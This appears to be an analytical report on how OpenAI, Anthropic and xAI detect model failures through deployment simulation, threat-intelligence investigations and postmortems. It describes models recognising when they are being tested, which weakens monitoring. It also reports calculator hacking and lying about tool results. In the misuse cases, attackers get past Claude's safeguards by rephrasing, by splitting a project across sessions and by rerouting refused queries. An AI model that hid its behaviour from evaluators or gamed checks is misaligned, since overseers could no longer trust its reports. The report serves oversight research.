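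Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original sessions, which came from several models. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* says the model "doesn't realize it's being tested", which is a fair summary of the results for GPT-5.2 in chat but fits Astra's coding simulation less well.

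OpenAI then looked only at tasks in which neither model had shown this awareness, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that the awareness explains Astra's improvement, but doesn't rule it out. The check excludes only tasks in which a model expressed the awareness in writing, and Astra's written reasoning is less revealing than Sol's.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found signs that Astra knew it was being tested in 41 to 51 percent of samples from Apollo's own artificial scenarios, depending on how long Astra was allowed to reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in these scenarios were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Transformer, a publication about AI, quoted this conclusion and argued that a model which recognises tests and can control its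 written reasoning would be very hard to monitor. The same objection applies to any simulation that a model can recognise, although neither Apollo nor Transformer was criticising deployment simulation specifically.

### Faults too rare to appear

Even a perfectly realistic simulation can only find faults that occur in its sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. By the same formula as for a staged release, the chance of seeing it in a sample of one million is:

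1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

That is roughly a 10 percent chance. OpenAI would need about 30 million conversations for a 95 percent chance that at least one contained the fault, and the auditor might still overlook it. Yet if 500 million people each had one ChatGPT conversation a week, the fault would occur about 50 times a week.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a failure happens only in the 1 percent of conversations that involve dangerous chemicals, and in one of every 100,000 of those. A sample of one million such conversations would contain about ten failures, and OpenAI would divide the measured rate by 100 to get the rate for all conversations. OpenAI has since announced a tool called LASER, which helps pick out the conversations most worth evaluating.

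Targeted sampling works only if the developer guesses correctly where the risks are. It also can't show how people will use an ability the old model lacked, because nobody will have asked for it yet.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to their release. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three models. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. The 1.75 average is higher than the median of 1.5 because a few large errors pull it up. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would show a particular fault less often, they were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent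 for guessing.

WildChat predicts a new model's behaviour surprisingly well for old data made up mostly of very short chats. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3 percent contained only a greeting. Tests with WildChat even revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate. But prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to tool use, such as lying about what a tool returned. WildChat is therefore a poor way to judge agents, though it is useful for judging chatbots.

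Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the graders, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour in the answers. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

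Models that behave well in everyday chats may also be safer when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores may also mostly reflect everyday faults, which would be less reassuring. They admit that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models because it applies the same standards of good behaviour. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so it may have the same bias.

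An outsider who makes a forecast from WildChat can't check it, because only the developer can measure how often the model actually behaves that way after release. OpenAI has encouraged other developers to test public data against their own private conversations. Those tests would show whether WildChat predicts the behaviour of models like Claude and Gemini as well as it predicts ChatGPT's.

Anthropic has also replayed past conversations, as it did before giving its staff access to Claude Mythos Preview. But to test Claude Opus 4.7 for sycophancy, it used conversations that had already gone wrong, so the results can't show how often that model will fail in ordinary use.

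### Which launch decisions has it changed?

OpenAI says insights from deployment simulation have helped "inform mitigations and deployment decisions", but it doesn't name any specific mitigation or decision in its announcement. Its system cards give more detail about the forecasts and how the company interpreted them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method "still experimental" and warned of significant biases in some estimates. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in coding tasks, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor. OpenAI treated these results as further evidence that GPT-5.5 was unlikely to misbehave severely when employees used it.

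Two months later, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40 percent more prohibited sexual content than GPT-5.5, a rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of answers before other safeguards took effect. OpenAI decided that this did not materially change the model's overall risk. It may have been right, since the rate was low and the increase might not have been real. Its statistical test raises a false alarm one time in ten, and OpenAI didn't adjust for checking many behaviours at once. But it didn't publish what predicted rate would have been high enough to delay the launch.

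The forecast about Sol's coding was followed by a more visible response. Right after reporting it, OpenAI advised users to supervise Sol's work, particularly on long tasks, and said that reducing such behaviour was a major focus of its research. The evidence that the simulation prompted this response is only circumstantial, because OpenAI's monitoring of employees had shown the same increase. OpenAI first released Sol only to a small group of partners, but it did so at the US government's request.

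GPT-6.1 Astra is the most obvious candidate for a launch that the method stopped. OpenAI cancelled it over the kind of behaviour that the coding simulations measure, but reports of the decision refer only to internal tests.

OpenAI's published forecasts have little track record so far. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it had changed the simulation too much to fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. It said it would prioritize such comparisons in future system cards.

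A fixed limit would make it easier to hold a company to its forecasts, but the forecasts' large errors would make the limit risky to rely on. Suppose OpenAI had decided to hold back GPT-5.4 if its forecast for calculator hacking exceeded 20 in 100,000 answers. The model would have passed with a forecast of 1.7, and users would then have encountered a rate of 35.2. To allow for a 21-fold error, OpenAI would have to hold back any model with a forecast above about 1 in 100,000. Most of the behaviours it tracked in GPT-5.4 would have failed that test.

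## What do threat-intelligence teams find, and what changes as a result?

Threat-intelligence teams investigate people who deliberately misuse a model, such as criminals, spies and propagandists. Deployment simulation reveals little about these people because it mostly replays the conversations of ordinary users. Investigations often lead a developer to ban accounts and build new detectors, and sometimes to limit who can use a capability. Examples of investigations that stopped or delayed a model's release are much harder to find.

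### From the first alert to the ban

An investigation can begin when an automated detector flags an account, when staff notice something odd or when an outsider sends a tip. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its investigators then review the activity to understand what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who is behind it. The company then bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its classifiers, policies and product safeguards. It may also pass information to governments and other companies.

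Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Kenyan case that went through nearly all of these steps. OpenAI had noticed repeat offenders on its own platform and told Anthropic. Anthropic searched its accounts and found one user ordering political posts in batches of exactly 50, written to sound like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans. Many of the posts praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The user also advertised shops this way. Anthropic removed the account and built detectors for this pattern, but never identified the user. It gave the operation the lowest of six ratings for reach because the posts hadn't spread beyond the operation's own network.

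Other cases are harder to judge. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made a virus more dangerous, but similar work helps scientists develop vaccines. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, told the New York Times that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to weaponise the research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic could ban the accounts anyway, because the service that gave the researchers access to Claude was evading Anthropic's regional limits on its use.

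### What 832 banned accounts showed

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for patterns across 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these accounts from a larger set because investigators had recorded enough detail to match the users' methods to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

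The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three things: how threatening the user appeared to be, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Traditional cybersecurity risk formulas multiply their terms instead. If a user built working malware with Claude's help but nobody had found a victim, multiplying by an impact of zero would make the whole score zero, and defenders might ignore the account. Adding the terms keeps the score above zero. The score therefore indicates how worrying a case is, without predicting whether an attack will succeed.

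The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. Most users wanted help with preparation. For example, 69 percent used Claude to develop malware or other tools, while only 6.5 percent used it to move between computers inside a network they had already broken into. That small group had unusually high scores. Some other kinds of work inside victims' networks became more common during the year.

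Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. For every 100 lower-risk accounts in the sample, there were about 50 higher-risk ones in the first half of the year and about 128 in the second. If the real mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become roughly two and a half times better at catching and documenting higher-risk accounts, relative to lower-risk ones, to produce this rise.

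The score draws partly on Anthropic's own classifiers, so a better classifier could have brought more dangerous accounts into the sample and also raised their scores. But the classifiers would have had to improve a lot in a short time to explain the whole rise, so some of it is probably real. The study also claims that the number of attackers using AI is growing, which a change in percentages within a selected group can't show.

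The study describes several changes to Anthropic's defences. The company updated the classifiers it uses to find the highest-risk users, and it is developing new signals to detect attacks that an AI agent runs largely by itself. On its most capable models, it now blocks prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, as they arrive, which can prevent harm that would otherwise happen before a user is banned.

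Attackers and defenders both look for weaknesses in software, so some requests could come from either. Anthropic routes the riskier ones through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals keep using Claude for defensive work.

Users can see that the blocking and the programme exist, but the study doesn't tie either to a particular finding. It links the classifier changes to the risk scores but gives no figures on how many more attackers the new versions catch or how often they flag innocent people.

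A verification programme also depends on verified users keeping control of their accounts. Anthropic describes attackers who stole customers' access keys and then worked under the customers' names. Some groups sought access to restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One attacker targeted about thirty AI companies in four days while trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access.

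### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign. According to Guru and colleagues, the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Most of the attackers they studied used Claude to write malicious code and prepare for attacks. This group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary security-testing tools so that the agent could run commands, examine the results and choose its next step.

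The campaign, which scored 100, stood out because the agent linked many stages of the attack with little human direction. A count of techniques would not have singled it out, because although the group used 30, compared with a median of 16 across the study, several low-risk users had more. Anthropic's new detection signals are meant to catch agents working in this way, so the case is fairly good evidence that an investigation changed what the company looks for. By September, Anthropic was reporting that the method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

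Outsiders have little they can use to check the study's account of the campaign. It names no victims and gives none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders would need to search their own records for the same group. Readers therefore can't establish from the study how much of the work Claude did by itself. The September report gives outsiders more to check, because it publishes addresses or domain names for some of its cases.

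### From a case to a new safeguard

The September report also describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group hid its purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed the whole project. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong.

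Anthropic banned the group's accounts and shared information about the threat with public and private partners. It also says its weapons investigations helped it improve its safeguards, and that it recently launched classifiers to detect and block work on explosives and weapons. This is reasonable evidence that the cases contributed to a new safeguard, but Anthropic doesn't say in the report whether the classifiers would have caught the Yemeni group. A classifier that examines one session at a time could still miss a project split across many sessions.

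Anthropic's response to distillation (training one model on another's answers) closely matches what its investigators found. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI labs of doing this covertly and on a huge scale, often through fake accounts. Claude's written reasoning is especially useful for training another model, and attackers often tried to extract it by altering the earlier part of a conversation. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from making such alterations. Programmers can confirm this change, but not how much distillation it prevents.

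The accusations against the labs deserve more caution because the labs compete with Anthropic. The Next Web notes that the Chinese government has rejected similar claims made in a US intelligence advisory.

The September report comes closest to describing a change in the model itself in its section on Chinese police surveillance. Claude refused to produce a report on people the authorities considered troublesome, but complied when the user rephrased the request. The document named ten private citizens to monitor or otherwise control. Anthropic admits its safeguards performed unevenly and says it is using the findings in model training. The report gives no test results showing that a newer model would keep refusing.

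### An operation that went ahead without ChatGPT

A model can refuse a request without stopping the person who made it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked in October 2025 for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of that month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

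OpenAI's investigators searched the public internet and found one of the hashtags mentioned in the progress report on several sites, alongside memes that matched the plan. Few people had seen the material. The YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and posts on X typically had no reactions. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's social media accounts within days.

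OpenAI banned the user, who had mainly used ChatGPT to polish progress reports, so the operation probably lost little more than editing help. The investigation was more valuable for revealing a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government. The user's documents referred to hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the operators ran themselves. OpenAI could publish these findings but couldn't shut down other developers' models.

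Some of OpenAI's findings have independent support. For instance, the company banned scammers who posed as lawyers and offered to recover money that people had lost in earlier frauds. The FBI and at least one law firm that the scammers impersonated have issued their own warnings. The evidence for how much money the scammers took is weaker, because OpenAI relied mainly on what they had typed into ChatGPT.

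### What other investigators can see

An AI developer may see an operation while someone is still preparing it, but usually can't see what happens to the material after it leaves the chatbot. Social media companies often discover the operation only once its posts are circulating. Technology companies' reports on misuse are therefore most useful when they cover different parts of the same activity.

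Microsoft reported in July 2026 on a method of spreading malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic found that Russian-speaking spies using this method had also used Claude to rebuild their malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic also cites a Google report on distillation as evidence that other developers face the same problem. In the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI welcomed reports from Google and Anthropic because they gave a more complete account of misuse. These companies broadly agree on the kinds of misuse that occur, but that doesn't independently confirm the details of each case.

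Researchers outside the industry can find operations that a developer has missed. One such group, All Eyes on Wagner, told Anthropic about a Russian speaker who was using Claude to write propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The station broadcast the operation's material every day, and Anthropic rated the operation's reach four out of six, the highest of any influence operation in its September report. Anthropic removed the account and built detectors for similar behaviour. But the station had been running since 2017, long before Claude existed, so it could presumably continue without the model.

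### What a ban achieves

A ban is the most common response and often the easiest to get around. After Anthropic banned the accounts connected with the virus research, the operator of the service regained access within days. The operator then changed the service so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

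In other cases, users have what they need before they are banned. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's work with Claude, but the system runs on local models, so the ban didn't affect it.

Bans can be worthwhile even when people return. They can interrupt a project and force its members to switch to new accounts or weaker models. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on a dangerous form of bird flu, but Anthropic's classifiers confined the discussion to some of the company's least capable models. Anthropic estimated that these models provided mainly clerical help, but outsiders can't check that estimate against the conversations.

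### Why the cases don't show how common misuse is

Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse". It chose the most notable and novel cases it had found. A report that describes nine influence operations therefore doesn't show that they are more common than ordinary fraud, or even that there were only nine.

Investigators are also more likely to catch careless people. Anthropic observes that users who openly state a harmful aim are often unsophisticated, while more capable users may make requests that look harmless until someone considers them together. OpenAI learned about the campaign against Takaichi because the user pasted internal documents into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes members of another influence operation who had ChatGPT edit their work reports. Investigators would have had much less to find if these operators had kept such documents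 out of ChatGPT.

Some misuse, like the spam network that Clio found, leaves no obvious sign in a single conversation. A Chinese company used Claude to pose as invented people on dating apps, and at least 25,000 users talked to them over two weeks. The company's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, with no sign that the company was charging people who thought they were talking to a human.

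People also move between providers. If a propagandist loses a ChatGPT account and opens a Claude account, OpenAI may see less misuse and Anthropic more, although the total hasn't changed. Anthropic says that employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI lab, gave up trying to distil Fable's cybersecurity abilities and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's records for Fable would think the problem had gone away.

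Comparing the 832 accounts in the cyber study with Anthropic's total bans doesn't give the share of bans that involved cyberattacks. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, whereas the study covers a full year and includes only some of the accounts that Anthropic investigated and banned for malicious cyber activity.

One person or operation can also use many accounts, and one account can serve many people. Anthropic reports that one propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, and that Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in one of its two main pools. In another case, a single account resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers. A rise in bans could therefore mean that misuse has increased, that detection has improved, or that one fraudster has automated sign-ups.

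OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. The count does not include networks that OpenAI failed to find.

Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This gives some context for its biology cases, but it can't show how common dangerous research is among Claude users in general. To estimate prevalence, a developer would need to check a random sample of all use and measure how often its reviewers made mistakes.

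### Whether investigations affect releases

Nearly all the cases in the September report involved Claude models already on general release. Only one, a distillation case, involved a model in the more capable Fable or Mythos classes. When such evidence arrives after release, a developer can often ban the users and improve its detectors, which is much less disruptive than withdrawing a model from everyone. Anthropic doesn't report withdrawing any model because of these cases.

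The cases appear to have had more influence on the terms of access. In two of them, researchers used Claude to study toxins, and Anthropic's biology classifier mostly allowed the work. Anthropic had designed the classifier to do so because similar compounds can become either medicines or weapons. It concluded from such cases that it could safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to trusted users. But it says it gave Fable 5 stronger biology restrictions mainly because its own evaluations left it uncertain about what its newer models can do.

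Guru and colleagues also say that Project Glasswing lets Anthropic study the offensive abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and design safeguards before attackers can use them. They don't say that findings from the banned accounts led Anthropic to restrict the model.

These investigations could affect future releases by giving developers new things to test. When Anthropic published its weapons cases, it also announced new evaluations of whether models can help develop conventional weapons or locate people from fragments of information. A worrying result could lead the company to delay a model or restrict access to it. The September report doesn't specify what results would lead to either decision.

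## What do postmortems show about faults that users noticed first?

Postmortems can show what went wrong with a model, when it happened and why the developer's tests missed it. They reveal much less about who approved the faulty change or why the company was slow to believe users' complaints. Anthropic published two postmortems about seven months apart, both on faults that users noticed before the company understood them. The second gives some evidence of how much Anthropic learned from the first.

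### What a good postmortem contains

A postmortem gives an incident's timeline, its causes and the changes made afterwards. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in a book about running large computer systems, recommends deciding in advance which incidents need one. Common triggers include lost data and a monitoring failure, which usually means a person found the problem before an automatic alarm did. Senior engineers then review the draft, checking among other things whether it explains the cause in enough depth.

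Google's engineers try to write postmortems without blaming anyone. They assume their colleagues meant well and ask why those colleagues had incomplete or wrong information. The approach comes from healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can be fatal and staff who fear punishment may hide them. An engineer commenting on *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* says he coined the term "blameless postmortem" in a post for the online marketplace Etsy.

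Google's later book also has a chapter called *Postmortem Culture*, which compares a bad postmortem with a good one. The bad one came out four months after the incident, with vague promises to "improve" things and no owner for most tasks. The good one came out within a week. It quantifies the damage and gives every task an owner, a priority and a verifiable end state.

A company may have learned from a failure even if a similar one happens later. Engineers at Google ran a program twice to erase the disks of one rack of retired machines. The second time, the program's list of machines was empty, which it treated as a command to erase every machine of that type worldwide. Google then spent weeks adding safety checks, and because of them a similar incident three years later did far less damage.

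### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that worsened Claude Code, its programming agent, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which the company published on 23 April.

| Change | In effect | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 |
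| System prompt instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | 4 |

User feedback helped cause the first fault. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, some users complained that it occasionally thought for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests found that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium effort the default. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. After more complaints, the company reversed the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff".

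Some customers waited longer for the reversal than the postmortem suggests. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the update of 7 April raised the default effort level only for business subscribers and for customers using an API key or a cloud service. Individual subscribers using Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 got the higher default in version 2.1.117, which claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026) dates to 22 April. Max subscribers who stayed with Opus 4.6 therefore had the lower default for 49 days. The delay mattered less to those who moved to Opus 4.7 in mid-April, because that model's default effort level was above high (Anthropic, 2026).

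The second fault came from an attempt to make old sessions faster and cheaper to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model has a record of why it made each change to a program. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again on every later turn.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude to repair a payroll program and returns to the work after a ninety-minute lunch. Because of the bug, Claude can still see the changes it made that morning but not its reasons for them, so it may undo a change or repeat a test. Users reported this kind of forgetfulness. Anthropic believes the bug also made some people's usage allowances run out unusually fast, because the software had to process text that it would otherwise have stored.

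The third fault was an instruction in the system prompt, which Anthropic added because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy. It set a limit of 25 words between tool calls, and of 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the instruction had lowered scores by 3 percent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it.

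### Why Anthropic's checks were not enough

Anthropic's tests did detect the first problem. They showed that medium effort lowered the quality of the model's work, but the company misjudged how much users would mind.

The reasoning bug got past human and AI code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, a condition that is easy to leave out of a test. Some staff were also using an internal version of Claude Code built for trying new features. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When it later had two models review the faulty code along with the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

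Anthropic tested the length limit for several weeks, but with too narrow a set of evaluations. A 3 percent drop is also hard to detect in a small test. If Claude solved 77 percent of tasks instead of 80 percent, Anthropic would need about 2,900 tasks per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, by the formula for A/B tests. It would need fewer if both versions were given the same tasks, but a test with a few hundred could still easily miss the drop. In the postmortem, Anthropic didn't name the evaluation, say whether 3 percent meant percentage points, or give a margin of error.

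The complaints seemed random because each change affected different people. A user who had chosen high effort would not have noticed the first fault, and a user who finished each job in one sitting would have avoided the second. According to Anthropic's dates, these two faults overlapped for 12 days, and none of the three was present between 10 and 16 April. But individual subscribers on older models still had medium effort that week, so the decline could have seemed continuous to them.

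Anthropic's release notes did little to help users tell the causes apart. The company had announced the change in effort, but the notes for 16 April don't mention the length limit. Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug in a version whose notes list dozens of repairs, but no entry clearly describes that bug.

### What a useful bug report adds

Anthropic says that user reports submitted through Claude Code, and specific, reproducible examples posted online, allowed it to find and fix the faults. An engineer can learn almost nothing from a remark that Claude has become stupid, but a report from a particular session may show which model and settings the person used, how long they were away and when the answers got worse.

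Privacy rules make user reports more valuable. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that engineers have limited access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. Staff may therefore know that users are unhappy but be unable to read the conversations that upset them.

In early April 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked for this kind of evidence on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He asked a critic to file a bug report and share its ID number so that the team could check whether the behaviour was a fault or "within variance". Other users posted numbers too. Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug within days, but its postmortem doesn't connect the fix to any particular report. There is strong evidence that user reports helped, but only circumstantial evidence that this exchange did.

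Bug reports work best when skilled people are watching closely. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who pointed out that in an automated process, nobody may notice a decline until several tasks later. Novice programmers may not recognise bad code at all. A fault could therefore affect novices and people running automated processes without either group reporting it.

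### The faults of August 2025

Anthropic had described a similar failure in September 2025. That postmortem covers three faults in the infrastructure that runs its models.

The first sent some short requests to servers set up for very long documents. It lasted from 5 August until Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, though the fix took longer to reach some cloud customers. The second lasted eight days and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or errors into code. In the third, a calculation meant to find the most probable next words sometimes discarded the top one. An earlier workaround had hidden this bug, but Anthropic removed the workaround because it thought it had solved the underlying problem. It reversed that change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

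At first, the routing fault affected only 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose users complain about 1 in 1,000 normal answers and 5 in 1,000 degraded ones. The fault would then raise total complaints by about 3 percent, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. A later change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share of affected requests, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. Under the same assumption, complaints in that hour would be 64 percent higher than without the fault.

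A company-wide total can also hide how badly some people are affected. Once the system had sent a user's request to the wrong server, it tended to send their next requests there too, so one person might get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague had no trouble. Grouping complaints by server could have revealed the pattern earlier than counting them all together.

Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also lacked a clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but staff didn't immediately link the two.

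### Had Anthropic learned from them?

In September 2025, Anthropic said it had developed more sensitive evaluations. It promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use and to build better tools for investigating user reports. The April postmortem doesn't mention these promises, so outsiders can't tell from it how many Anthropic had kept by March.

A little indirect evidence comes from 2026, when Anthropic was immediately able to confirm that the API and the systems running the model were unaffected. Continuous testing could explain this, although the company doesn't describe how it checked. Anthropic also spent a week searching for the reasoning bug, but this is only weak evidence against the new investigation tools because the bug was unusually hard to reproduce.

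The faults of 2026 were new ones in Claude Code, not in the systems that run the model, so fixing the servers could not have prevented them. But Anthropic seems to have applied the lessons of 2025 too narrowly, because it again relied on evaluations that missed real declines and struggled to connect complaints with its own changes.

Anthropic's remedies support this reading. According to the 2025 postmortem, it normally tried infrastructure changes on small groups first. In April 2026, it promised to gradually roll out any change that might make Claude less intelligent, which suggests that it had not been doing this consistently for Claude Code. Comparing complaints from users with and without each change would have helped staff distinguish a real decline from normal variation.

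Anthropic also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have "a larger share" of staff use the public version. These remedies closely match the causes it found. But Anthropic set no deadlines and didn't say how large the share would be, so the second promise is too vague to verify by Google's standard.

Anthropic published its explanation 43 days after the first fault began in the 2025 case, and 50 days after in the 2026 case. Unlike with Google's second accident, there is no public sign that earlier remedies reduced the harm in Anthropic's second case.

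### Were the complaints dismissed?

Many users thought Anthropic had spent those weeks telling them nothing was wrong. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's early statements implied users were largely to blame, and that some customers said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic explained that early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, which was almost word for word what it had said in September 2025.

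The most detailed complaint was an analysis attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. InfoQ reports that it covered 6,852 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude was doing less research before editing code. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that incidents such as giving up early or asking for unnecessary permission had risen from zero in early March to about ten a day.

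Cherny thanked the writer but disputed part of the analysis. He said Claude Code had stopped displaying the model's reasoning, so the saved transcripts could make Claude seem to be thinking less when it wasn't. This was a reasonable objection to one measurement, but it didn't explain the change in how Claude worked. He also called medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users but promised to test high effort for business customers. Anthropic restored high effort for those customers on 7 April.

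Anthropic's postmortem doesn't confirm the analysis's claim that Claude's reasoning had already become much shallower in February, before any of the three faults. Cherny had pointed to another change that month, which let the model decide how long to think. The postmortem doesn't discuss that change, so it leaves the February complaints unresolved.

Anthropic's defence is strongest for the reasoning bug, which was intermittent and hard to reproduce, and weakest for the change in effort, which lasted longest. Anthropic deliberately chose a setting that its own tests showed was less intelligent, and it knew when it had made the change. When users then complained that Claude Code was less intelligent, staff didn't need a sensitive statistical test to suspect a connection.

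Anthropic could reasonably have believed that most people preferred faster answers, but it could have told them much sooner that it was investigating. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident as well as a detailed explanation afterwards. One Hacker News user did not know about the lower setting until the quality of Claude's work collapsed, and lost perhaps a day repairing the results. An early warning would have let such users change the setting.

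### When public outrage is the alarm

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to users in public on the social network X, so anyone can see some of its failures. On 14 May 2025, it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. Users noticed, and the problem stopped after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

xAI explained that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt and had got around its review process. The company promised stricter controls on prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok around the clock. It also published its system prompts so that the public could examine every alteration, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports.

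This account gives an immediate cause but omits most of what a good postmortem would explain. xAI did not disclose who made the change, how that person had the access to do so, or why nobody inside the company noticed. Under Google's approach, a postmortem would need to answer the last two questions but would not need to name the person. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for a failure in February, and attributed that one to a former OpenAI employee, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*. If one person could still bypass review three months later, blaming that employee had not fixed the review process.

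Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, as Czopek (2025) found in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Because xAI had published the instructions, outsiders could identify a possible cause before the company gave its full explanation.

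xAI apologised later that week. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its statement that an update containing "deprecated code" had made Grok susceptible to posts on X, including extremist ones. The code had been active for 16 hours, and xAI said it had removed it and redesigned the system, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

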